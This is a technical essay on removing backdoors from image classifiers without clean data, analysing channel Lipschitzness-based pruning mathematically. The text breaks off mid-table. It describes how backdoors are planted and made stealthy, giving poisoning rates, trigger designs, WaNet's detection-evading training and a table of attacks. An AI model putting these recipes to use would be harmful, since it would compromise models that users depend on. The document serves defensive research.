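# Removing Backdoors Without Data: Pruning by Channel Lipschitz Constants and Weight Statistics

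## Backdoors, trigger channels and defence without data

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in the model's weights. The classifier does about as well as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger, it returns the label the attacker chose. The stock example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a classifier for US street signs that works normally but labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. Gu et al. were concerned about the supply chain for models. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, and they cannot see what went into the weights.

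Most methods for removing a backdoor need some clean images, but a much smaller group uses only the network's weights. The best known is channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. CLP looks for suspicious channels (the separate feature maps that a network's layers compute) by estimating how strongly their weights could amplify a small change in the input. The method depends on only a limited number of channels reacting strongly to the trigger, so that a defender who finds these trigger channels can switch them off and keep the rest.

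### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. Suppose the attacker picks "bird" as the target class. They take 75 training images at random, overwrite a 3×3 block in one corner of each with a fixed black-and-white pattern, and change the labels to "bird". A network trained on this set, even with training code the attacker hasn't touched, learns to answer "bird" both for birds and for new photographs that contain the pattern. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this experiment in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that about 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the set, were enough for a very effective attack.

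Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without having seen the model or the rest of the training set. They assumed the attacker was an insider on a data-collection team. Around 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 gave them a success rate above 90% against face-recognition systems. In their motivating example, the trigger is a pair of reading glasses, and the system identifies anyone wearing them as a person the attacker chose.

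The second route is control of the training itself. The attacker is the contractor, or whoever uploaded the model, and can change the data, the learning rate or the loss, or even set weights by hand. Gu and colleagues put two limits on this attacker. The model must reach the accuracy the user expects on a validation set that the attacker never sees, and it must have the architecture the user asked for. Because of the second limit, the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector to the network, so the detector has to be in the same layers, and among the same channels, as the features for ordinary images.

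*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shows how an attacker who controls training can make a backdoor harder to detect. Its trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the whole image, which people find hard to notice. Networks trained in the usual poisoned way learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping operation instead of the warp itself, and an existing defence caught them. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a third kind of training example, images with a randomly disturbed warp and their correct label. These made up 20% of the images, while 10% had the real warp and the target label, and the rest were clean. The network then had to learn the specific warp used as the trigger.

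Testing on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger. In the street-sign study, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Retraining for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US sign classifier to Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

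### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy (ACC, or BA for "benign accuracy" in some papers) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that end up in the target class, counting only images that did not belong there to begin with. In the notation of Turner and colleagues, with $T$ the operation that adds the trigger and $t$ the target class,

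$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right].$$

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images are birds, and a model with no backdoor will label most of them "bird" with or without a patch in the corner. Without the exclusion, that model would score nearly 10%.

It is easy to do well on either accuracy or ASR alone. Doing nothing preserves accuracy, and a network that answers "truck" to every image has an ASR of zero when the target is "bird". Less extreme versions of both failures occur in practice. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested several defences on the same backdoored networks. Fine-pruning, an early method, left one of them with 93.08% accuracy, a loss of little more than a point, but an ASR of 99.99%. Another method, reconstructive neuron pruning,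 cut the ASR of a different attack from 99.67% to 1.56%, but accuracy fell from 92.74% to 78.63%.

The bird example is an "all-to-one" attack because it has a single target class. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts each image to the next class, so that class 3 becomes class 4, and the attack succeeds when the network predicts that next class. The network has to recognise the true class before it can shift it, which is probably why all-to-all success tends to be slightly lower than clean accuracy. For one such model, Zheng and colleagues measured 93.89% attack success and 94.60% clean accuracy.

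### Channels, batch normalisation and pruning

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of feature maps (for the first layer, the three colour planes of the image) and computes a new stack. Each new map, called a channel, comes from one filter, a small block of weights that is often 3×3 in height and width and always as deep as the incoming stack. A 3×3 filter in the first layer therefore has 3×3×3 = 27 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and writes the sum of the products into the new map. Because every value in a channel comes from the same filter, the backdoor literature often calls the whole channel a "neuron". An activation function follows, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

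A very simple trigger channel is the output of a first-layer filter with positive weights where the attacker's corner pattern is white and negative weights where it is black. The channel gives an unusually large value at that corner when the patch is there and an ordinary value when it isn't. In a real network, the detection builds up over several layers, and the channels worth finding are often deep in the network, where a layer may have 512 channels.

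Between the convolution and the activation function most modern image networks put batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. If $z$ is a value in the channel, the output is

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the channel's mean and variance. During training the layer computes $\mu$ and $s^2$ from the current batch of images. At inference time, when the finished model is in use, it takes fixed averages stored during training. Every term except $z$ is then a constant, and batch normalisation comes down to multiplying the channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}$ and adding a number.

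Zheng and colleagues treat a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear layer. This matters when inspecting weights, because the filters alone don't determine how sensitive a channel is to its input. If two filters have identical weights, but batch normalisation multiplies the output of one by 0.5 and the other by 20, the second channel is forty times as sensitive.

Pruning a channel sets all of its filter's weights to zero. The channel's output no longer depends on the image and becomes zero, or a constant if the shift $\beta$ and its companion parameters are left in place. The layer keeps its shape, so this doesn't by itself make the network smaller or faster. Pruning also removes whatever the channel contributed to ordinary classification, so pruning too many channels lowers accuracy. Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean and Compact*, point out that in published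 results for several pruning defences, accuracy drops badly once a tenth of the neurons are removed.

The method works only if the backdoor is concentrated in certain channels. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes this whole family of defences as assuming that specific subsets of a network's convolutional components are responsible for the backdoor behaviour. Common attacks provide decent evidence for this assumption. Xu and Koffas measured how much each channel's output changes when the trigger appears (the trigger-activated change, which only someone who knows the trigger can compute) and found that some channels changed much more than the rest. But this evidence comes only from attacks people have tried, and an attacker who controls training has some influence over how concentrated the backdoor is.

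### The attacks by name

Fourteen attacks recur in the experiments on data-free pruning. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether the attacker has access to the training data or to the training process. The table adds a third category, direct access to the finished model.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pastes a fixed patch onto some images and relabels them | Data |
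| Blended | Mixes a faint pattern into the whole image and relabels it | Data |
| Label-consistent (also clean-label, CLA or LC) | Adds the trigger only to correctly labelled target-class images, after distorting them slightly so that the trigger is the easier cue | Data |
| Trojan | Designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains the network | Model |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly and smoothly | Training |
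| Input-aware (IAB or IAD) | Generates a different trigger for every image | Training |
| Sample-specific (SSBA) | Also gives every image its own trigger, through poisoned data | Data |
| AdvDoor | Uses as trigger a small perturbation that already pushes images towards the target class | Data |
| Narcissus | Optimises a faint trigger on a substitute model and adds it to target-class images without changing labels | Data |
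| Adap-Blend | Blends in varied triggers, leaves some triggered images correctly labelled, and uses a stronger trigger at test time | Data |
| Bpp | Reduces the number of colour levels in the image (quantisation) | Training |
| SSDT | Makes the trigger work only on images from chosen source classes | Training |
| DFST | Uses a change in the image's features as a whole as the trigger, in place of a patch | Training |
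| DFBA | Writes a path of one neuron per layer, up to the output layer, straight into the weights, with no data and no retraining | Model |

Turner and colleagues found that the label-consistent attack failed when they only added the patch to correctly labelled images, since a network that can already recognise a bird gains nothing from the patch. The attack therefore also distorts the images, which makes the birds harder to recognise and leads the network to rely on the patch.

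The same attack name in this table can refer to different experimental setups. Zheng and colleagues poison 10% of the training images by default, while Xu and Koffas poison 5%. Xu and Koffas describe the original Blended trigger as a Hello Kitty picture, but in their own experiments they use random noise mixed in at 20%. If two papers reach different conclusions about whether a defence stops "Blended", differences in the attack may be part of the reason.

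### A defender with a model and no images

Phan and colleagues describe a defender who has only a suspicious model, with no training data, no knowledge of how the model was trained, and no unlabelled images from elsewhere. A hospital or bank might be in this position after taking over a model whose training records are confidential. The defender needs access to the model's weights, so this setting excludes customers who can only send images to a remote service.

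The original training set may not help much, because it may itself be poisoned. Turner and colleagues planted 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and tried to find them with a classifier trained on 1,024 trustworthy examples. The 300 or so images with the highest loss under this classifier included about 20 of the poisoned ones. That is enough to reveal the attack, but it leaves most of the poisoned images in the set, and the method needs trustworthy examples.

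Without images the defender loses three ordinary tools. The most basic is measurement. There is no way to compute clean accuracy, so a pruning step that wrecks the classifier looks the same as one that cures it. (The attack success rate is out of reach for every real defender, with or without images, since the trigger is secret. Only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can report it.)

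A defender without clean data also cannot fine-tune the network after pruning. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on clean data, and it is the usual way to recover lost accuracy. According to Lin and colleagues, one pruning method that relies on this step tends to lose more than 10% of clean accuracy when the defender skips it.

The third thing a defender loses without data is the ability to tune the method. Every pruning method has a setting that determines how much to prune, and people normally choose it by trial and error. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a procedure for fine-pruning models that handle images and text. It tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95%, keeps the largest that lowers clean performance by no more than 2.5%, and then fine-tunes on 1,000 clean samples. Every step requires clean data. A data-free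 method therefore needs its setting fixed in advance, usually based on someone else's experiments with other models.

The two most common baselines, fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), both need clean data. Fine-pruning removes the channels that clean images hardly activate, then fine-tunes the rest. ANP uses clean images to search for small weight changes that activate the backdoor, and removes the neurons most sensitive to those changes. According to Phan and colleagues, such methods usually need 1% to 5% of the training data. Of the nine backdoor removal methods that Xu and Koffas compared, only CLP needed no clean data.

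Data-free defences use no real images, but some still run a model on other inputs. CLP does not run the network and only does arithmetic on the weights. Lin and colleagues feed the network random noise with random labels and see which weights change. Phan and colleagues first purify and compress the suspicious model, then generate synthetic images from the result and use them for fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the purified network learns from the original backdoored one, which is more accurate on ordinary images, so it can relearn the backdoor as it regains accuracy. Phan and colleagues had to design their method to avoid this.

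## The channel Lipschitz constant and what is computed from the weights

CLP never runs an image through the network, so it needs a measure of sensitivity that a defender can work out from the weights alone. Zheng and colleagues start from the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. A function $g$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the number $L$ if

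$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad\text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$, written $\|g\|_{\text{Lip}}$, is the smallest $L$ such that $\|g(x)-g(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. For $g(x)=3x+5$ it is 3. Because the constant is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, a single pair can make it large, and most of these inputs look nothing like photographs.

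The double bars with the subscript 2 denote the 2-norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An image here is a list of numbers, 3,072 of them in CIFAR-10, and a channel's output is the list of all the values in its map. The choice of norm affects what counts as a small change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a 3×3 corner patch that shifts each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 moves the image by $0.5\sqrt{27}\approx 2.6$. A faint pattern that shifts all 3,072 values by 0.05 moves it by about 2.8. The two triggers are therefore about the same size in the 2-norm, though the patch is ten times larger when measured by the biggest change to any one value. Zheng and colleagues say they use the 2-norm for simplicity.

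### Spectral norm

A linear layer computes $f(x)=Wx+b$. The bias $b$ cancels when we subtract two outputs, which leaves $W(x-x')$, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector:

$$\sigma(W)=\max_{z\neq 0}\frac{\|Wz\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

This is the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 3 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3.

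If the matrix has only one row $w$, its output is the single number $w\cdot z$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\|w\|_2\|z\|_2$, with equality when $z$ points in the same direction as $w$. So the spectral norm of a one-row matrix is the row's Euclidean norm, $\|w\|_2$.

### From one layer to a channel deep in the network

Suppose two images are a distance $\delta$ apart. After the first layer their difference has length at most $\sigma(W^{(1)})\,\delta$. ReLU can't increase it, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart, so ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. The second layer multiplies the difference by at most $\sigma(W^{(2)})$, and so on through all $L$ layers of the network $F$:

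$$\|F\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \prod_{l=1}^{L}\sigma(W^{(l)}).$$

The bound is standard. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, derives it in the same way for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

Zheng and colleagues apply the argument to a single channel. They treat the map from the input image to channel $k$ of layer $l$ as a function of its own, $F^{(l)}_k$, and its Lipschitz constant is the channel Lipschitz constant (CLC). The chain is the same as before up to layer $l-1$. At layer $l$ only the weights of channel $k$ count, and in a fully connected layer those weights are one row, $w^{(l)}_k$. This gives

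$$\|F^{(l)}_k\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \|w^{(l)}_k\|_2\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

The right-hand side is the upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC). If the first two layers have spectral norms 2 and 1.5 and the channel's row in the third layer has length 0.8, the UCLC is 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4.

The derivation assumes that the layers come one after another. ResNet-18, the network in most of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, doesn't meet this assumption because each block has a shortcut that adds a copy of the block's input to the result. When two functions are summed, their constants add instead of multiplying (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018, *Lipschitz-Margin Training*). If a block's two layers each have norm 0.5, the product is 0.25, but with the shortcut the block can enlarge a change to 1.25 times its size. The product over a ResNet's convolutions is therefore not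 strictly an upper bound.

This does not harm CLP, which never uses the product. All the channels in a layer receive the same input, so the earlier layers contribute the same factor $P$ to each channel's bound. With row lengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 2.4 and $P=3$, the UCLCs are 2.4, 2.7 and 7.2, and the ratios between the channels are the same with or without $P$. CLP only tests whether a channel is an outlier within its own layer. The layer's mean and standard deviation also scale with $P$, so the defender can leave it out and compare the channels' own norms.

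### How loose the product is

The cancellation is exact for the UCLC but not for the CLC itself. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1. In the second layer, channel A multiplies the first result by 1 and channel B multiplies the second by 2. The true constants are 10 for A and 0.2 for B. Both UCLCs include the first layer's norm, 10, as a factor, so they are 10 for A and 20 for B. Judged by the UCLC, B is twice as sensitive as A, but its true constant is fifty times smaller.

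The product bound is reached only if each layer's output difference points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which need not happen in a trained network. For a small network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound on the Lipschitz constant that was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find. Their search may have missed the steepest point, so the true gap may be smaller. When they trained the network to keep its bound low, the ratio fell to 1.42.

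*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) also describes the product as "often quite loose". *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces part of this looseness to the activation function. The product must be a valid bound for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1, including the absolute value, whose slope is −1 for negative inputs. Tighter methods use the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) points out.

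A bound that is 40 times too large for every channel in a layer would still rank the channels correctly. Looseness that varies from channel to channel, as it does between A and B, could make CLP misrank them, and these whole-network measurements don't show how common such variation is.

### Folding in batch normalisation

The number that batch normalisation adds to a channel has no effect on a Lipschitz constant, so only the fixed gain matters:

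$$a_k=\frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{s_k^2+\epsilon}},$$

which is the learned scale divided by the running standard deviation. Multiplying a filter's output by $a_k$ is the same as multiplying every weight in the filter by $a_k$. The norm of channel $k$ in the combined layer is therefore $|a_k|$ times the norm of its filter. (Layer normalisation recomputes its statistics for every input and does not fold in this way.)

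For one channel this step is exact. For a whole layer, combining the convolution with the gains before taking the norm can give a tighter bound. Suppose a layer has two filters that read separate inputs, with norms 4 and 1 and gains 0.25 and 4. The combined layer has norm 4, but multiplying the convolution's norm by the largest gain gives 16. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise notes that methods that treat the two separately give a bound that is correct but not tight.

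It also has experimental evidence that the gain matters. When training held a convolution's spectral norm down, the norm of the batch normalisation after it rose to compensate. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with its convolutions clipped to norm 1, the norm of a convolution together with its batch normalisation was still much larger than 1. A defender who looked only at the filters in that network would badly underestimate the norms of some layers.

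### The matrix behind a convolution

In a convolutional layer, a channel's weights form a matrix with many rows instead of the single row used so far, because the filter produces one output value at every position in the map. With $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels on an $n\times n$ map, this matrix has $n^2$ rows and $c_{\text{in}}n^2$ columns. Each row holds the same filter weights, shifted by one position, and zeros everywhere else. For 64 input channels on a 32×32 map, the matrix has about 67 million entries, although a 3×3 filter has only 576 weights. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) report that the matrix for a whole layer, in this case a typical first layer on ImageNet pictures, has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

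The number that belongs in the UCLC is the spectral norm of this big matrix. Zheng and colleagues don't compute it, on the grounds that building the matrix takes too much time and memory. They take the channel's filter, of size $c_{\text{in}}\times h\times w$, and reshape it into a small matrix $K$ with one row per input channel and one column for each of the $hw$ positions in the filter. CLP uses the spectral norm of $K$, after the scaling by batch normalisation. The channel score is

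$$\text{score}_k=|a_k|\,\sigma(K_k).$$

Their justification is practical: earlier work had used a reshaped kernel as an approximation, and the results in their own experiments were acceptable.

The gain multiplies both the score and the true norm, so the question is how far $\sigma(K)$ can be from $\tau$, the true norm of the convolution. This is easiest to derive for circular padding, where a filter that runs off the right edge of the map continues from the left edge. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) derives the exact singular values for this case.

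Any map is a sum of waves of different vertical and horizontal frequencies. A circular convolution never mixes frequencies: if a wave goes in, the same wave comes out, rescaled and shifted. For a frequency $\omega$, let $e_\omega$ be the list of $hw$ complex numbers that gives the wave's phase at each position under the filter. The factors by which the filter multiplies that wave in each of the input channels are then the entries of $Ke_\omega$. The single output channel adds up these contributions, so at each frequency the layer acts as a matrix with one row, and the norm of one row is its length. The Fourier transform preserves lengths apart from a constant factor, so the norm of the whole convolution is the largest of these:

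$$\tau=\max_\omega \|Ke_\omega\|_2.$$

*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for several input channels and one output channel, which is the case CLP needs.

Every entry of $e_\omega$ has absolute value 1, so $e_\omega$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt{hw}$. $K$ can stretch it by a factor of at most $\sigma(K)$, so $\tau\le\sqrt{hw}\,\sigma(K)$.

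For the lower limit, feed the layer a copy of the filter itself, placed at one spot on an otherwise blank input. The output at that spot is the sum of the squared weights, $\|K\|_F^2$, where $\|K\|_F$ is the plain length of the filter written as one long list. The input has length $\|K\|_F$, so the layer has stretched it by a factor of at least $\|K\|_F$. And $\|K\|_F$ is never smaller than $\sigma(K)$, because its square is the sum of the squares of all the singular values of $K$, the largest included. Together,

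$$\sigma(K)\;\le\;\|K\|_F\;\le\;\tau\;\le\;\sqrt{hw}\,\sigma(K).$$

Singla and Feizi prove the upper bound for whole layers and for four ways of reshaping the kernel. When there is one output channel, one of the four reshaped matrices is the transpose of CLP's matrix.

Real networks mostly pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, but this changes little. If we surround the map with a border of zeros, a filter that wraps around meets only zeros, so a zero-padded convolution has at most the norm of a circular one on a slightly larger map. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) proves this for one input channel, and the argument carries over to several. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds for zero padding directly, with the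 same factor $\sqrt{hw}$. A layer with a stride skips some outputs, which removes rows from the big matrix. Removing rows cannot raise the norm, and the lower bound still holds at any position the layer keeps.

### An error that doesn't cancel

For a 3×3 filter, the true norm is between one and three times the score. The two are equal for a 1×1 filter, and for the 7×7 filters at the start of the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, the norm can be up to seven times the score. The score is therefore a lower bound on the norm, while the product over earlier layers is an overestimate, so multiplying the two would give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the CLC.

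Unlike $P$, the error from reshaping can differ between channels in a layer. If one channel with a 3×3 filter scores more than three times as high as another, its true norm is certainly larger. If the ratio is smaller, either channel may have the larger true norm.

For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Singla and Feizi list the exact norm of each layer alongside four reshaped values multiplied by $\sqrt{hw}$. Without the $\sqrt{hw}$, the reshaping that corresponds to CLP's underestimates the norm in all 16 layers with 3×3 filters, by factors from 1.5 to 2.95. In the four deepest of these layers, which have 512 output channels, the factor is between 2.6 and 2.95. These figures are for whole layers, and the spread among the channels of one layer could be narrower or wider, but they rule out the possibility that reshaping is nearly exact on trained networks. Sedghi and colleagues, discussing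 a slightly different reshaping, had already warned that the norm of a reshaped kernel is "often quite different" from the true one.

Zheng and colleagues accept this error because of the computation needed to build the big matrix, but this reason is weaker than it looks, since the method of Sedghi and colleagues never builds the matrix and fits in two lines of code. The calculation is even simpler for a single channel. It takes the Fourier transform of each input channel's slice of the filter, adds up the squared magnitudes at each frequency, and takes the square root of the largest sum. With 512 input channels and a 4×4 map, that means 512 small transforms and 16 sums. The result is exact only for circular padding without a stride, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues caution that using the method for other layers can cause large errors. Their alternative repeatedly applies the layer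 and its gradient, and works for any padding or stride. Both methods require the size of the feature map, which $\sigma(K)$ does not depend on.

### Two kernels in the wrong order

The smallest example of a wrong ranking has one input channel and no batch normalisation, so $K$ is a single row of nine numbers and the score is the Euclidean norm of that row.

| 3×3 kernel | Score | True norm (circular padding) |
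|---|---|---|
| Nine entries of 1/3 | $\sqrt{9\times\tfrac19}=1$ | 3 |
| One entry of 1.5, the rest zero | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first kernel adds up nine neighbouring values and divides by three. On a map where every value is the same, the output is three times the input, so the norm is at least 3. The upper limit is $\sqrt{9}\times 1 = 3$, so the norm is exactly 3. The second kernel copies the input, possibly shifted, and multiplies it by 1.5, so its norm is 1.5. CLP would rank the second channel as more sensitive, although the first can amplify a change twice as much.

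The problem also affects filters that don't smooth. If the signs in the first kernel alternate like a checkerboard, the score is still 1. On a map with an even number of rows and columns, the true norm is still 3, now for a checkerboard input. Zero padding reduces the output at the edges, which lowers the averaging kernel's norm to about 2.98 on a 32×32 map and 2.28 on a 4×4 map, both still well above 1.5.

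With several input channels, the score can go wrong in another way. Suppose a filter has nine input channels and nine positions, and reads the $i$-th channel only at the $i$-th position, with weight 1. Then $K$ is the 9×9 identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1, so the score is 1. The true norm is 3, and so is the length of the filter, $\|K\|_F$. The length is as easy to compute as the score, and by the chain of inequalities above it is never further from the true norm. But it may not give a better ranking. In the example with one input channel, the length equals the score, and both put the two kernels in the wrong order.

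Two networks that compute the same function can have different scores. For example, doubling a channel's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and halving the next-layer weights applied to that channel doubles its score but leaves the network's output unchanged.

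## Why a trigger channel might have a high score

The channel score covers every possible change in the input, but a defender wants to know which channels react to one particular change, the attacker's trigger. Zheng and colleagues link the score to the trigger with a short argument and a scatter plot. One step of the argument is a mathematical fact, and the rest depends on what happens when a network learns a backdoor.

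### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues measure a channel's reaction to the trigger by its trigger-activated change (TAC). They run each test image through the network twice, once as it is and once with the trigger added, and take the length of the difference between the channel's two outputs. TAC is the average of these lengths. If $F^{(l)}_k$ is the map from the input image to channel $k$ of layer $l$, $T$ adds the trigger, and there are $N$ test images,

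$$\text{TAC}^{(l)}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left\|F^{(l)}_k(x)-F^{(l)}_k(T(x))\right\|_2 .$$

For example, if the trigger changes two values in a channel's map by 3 and 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the length of the change for that image is 5.

TAC averages the lengths of the changes, so it ignores their direction. If the trigger raises a channel's single output value by 2 in half of the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the channel has a TAC of 2, although its average change is zero. TAC also uses the output before ReLU, so a channel can have a high TAC without changing the next layer's input. For example, if the trigger moves a value from −6 to −1, TAC counts a change of 5, but ReLU turns both values into zero.

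### The argument

Spelled out, the reasoning behind CLP goes like this:

1. A trigger changes the input only slightly.
2. This small change causes a large change in some channels.
3. Those channels therefore have a high Lipschitz constant.
4. Ordinary channels do not.
5. So the channels with unusually high constants for their layer carry the backdoor.

The mathematics settles only the inference to a high Lipschitz constant. By the definition of the channel Lipschitz constant (CLC), adding the trigger to an image can change the channel's output by at most the CLC times the distance between the two images. If $d$ is the average distance by which the trigger moves an image, averaging over the test set gives

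$$\text{TAC}_k\le \text{CLC}_k\cdot d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{CLC}_k\ge\frac{\text{TAC}_k}{d}.$$

A channel with a TAC of 30 under a trigger that moves images by 2.5 must have a CLC of at least 12.

This guarantee is very weak for the channel's own norm, because the upper bound (UCLC) also includes $P$, the product of the earlier layers' norms. If nine earlier layers each have norm 2, $P$ is 512, and the channel's own norm only has to be at least 12/512, or about 0.023. Nearly every channel in a working network would meet that condition. A trigger channel could satisfy the inequality and still have the smallest norm in its layer, so the claim that trigger channels stand out needs other support.

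### How small the trigger is

"Small" here means small in the 2-norm, because that is the norm in the inequality. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the sizes of three typical triggers are:

| Trigger | Largest possible change to one value | 2-norm of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 1 | At most $\sqrt{27}\approx 5.2$ |
| Pattern mixed in at 20% | 0.2 | About 3.3 |
| Perturbation of at most 8/255 per value | 0.031 | At most 1.74 |

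The figure for the mixed-in pattern assumes a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 between the pattern and the image. The distance between them is then $0.3\sqrt{3072}\approx 16.6$, and mixing at 20% moves the image a fifth of that distance. Two unrelated photographs with the same root-mean-square difference would also be 16.6 apart, so all three triggers are small compared with the distance between ordinary pictures, and the premise holds for them.

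A smaller trigger needs a higher CLC to produce the same TAC. For a given TAC, the guaranteed minimum CLC is three times as high for a trigger of size 1.74 as for one of size 5.2. Xu and Koffas similarly conjecture that triggers people can't see need more influential features because they alter the pixels less.

Some measurements seem to support this. In *BAN*, a paper on detecting backdoored models, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) learned a mask that splits the last hidden layer into features that support the correct answer and the rest. They measured the network's classification loss using only the rest, and interpreted a high loss as a sign of strong backdoor features. The loss was 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for Blended, but 2.34 for WaNet, 2.25 for the input-aware attack and 2.80 for Bpp.

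I don't put much weight on these figures as evidence about trigger size. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the results for WaNet and the input-aware attack may only mean that the remainder contained little information of any kind. The loss also depends on the share of poisoned images. In BadNets models with the same kind of patch, it rose from 0.35 when 5% of the training images were poisoned to 2.06 at 10%.

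### Whether a few channels do the work

A trigger that flips the label must change the last hidden layer by some minimum amount. In ResNet-18 this layer passes 512 numbers, which we can write as a vector $h$, to the final classifier. The classifier gives each class $j$ the value $w_j\cdot h+b_j$ and picks the largest. Suppose the true class $y$ leads the target class $t$ by a margin $m$, and the trigger changes $h$ by a vector $s$. The target overtakes the true class only if $(w_t-w_y)\cdot s\ge m$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this requires

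$$\|s\|_2\ge\frac{m}{\|w_t-w_y\|_2}.$$

With a margin of 10 and a weight difference of length 2, the trigger must move $h$ by at least 5 to flip the label. One channel could change by 5, or all 512 channels could change by about 0.22 each. A flipped label therefore proves that $h$ moved by at least 5, but experiments are needed to show whether a few channels account for most of the change.

The experiments mostly show that a few channels are responsible for the backdoor. Xu and Koffas compared the trigger-activated change (TAC) of 512 channels near the end of ResNet-18 in backdoored and clean networks, and found substantially higher values in the backdoored ones. They then pruned every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold, trying different thresholds. For each of ten attacks, at least one threshold gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate.

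This is good evidence that the channels with high TAC cause the backdoor in those ten cases. It is a best case, because the experimenters knew the trigger and could see which threshold worked. It doesn't show whether the same channels have high scores.

### Norm and alignment

We can work out exactly how a channel's norm relates to its TAC. Every channel in a layer takes in the same feature maps, so the trigger presents all of them with the same incoming change, $\Delta$. Let $W_k$ be the full matrix of channel $k$, with batch normalisation folded in, and let $\nu_k$ be its true spectral norm. The channel's output then changes by $W_k\Delta$, and the length of this change is

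$$\|W_k\Delta\|_2=\nu_k\cdot\|\Delta\|_2\cdot\alpha_k,\qquad 0\le\alpha_k\le 1.$$

The alignment factor $\alpha_k$ is the share of the channel's maximum amplification that the change $\Delta$ receives. It is 1 when $\Delta$ points in the direction the channel amplifies most, and 0 when the channel doesn't respond to $\Delta$. If the channel has a single row of weights, $\alpha_k$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the weights and $\Delta$.

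Averaging over images keeps the same form. If $D$ is the average length of the incoming change, then

$$\text{TAC}_k=\nu_k\cdot D\cdot\bar\alpha_k,$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average alignment, with more weight on images where the incoming change is larger. $D$ is the same for the whole layer. A channel with a higher TAC than its neighbours must therefore have a higher norm, better alignment or both.

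The norm can give the wrong answer. Suppose the average incoming change has length 4, and most channels in the layer have norms close to 1.

| Channel | Norm | Alignment | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

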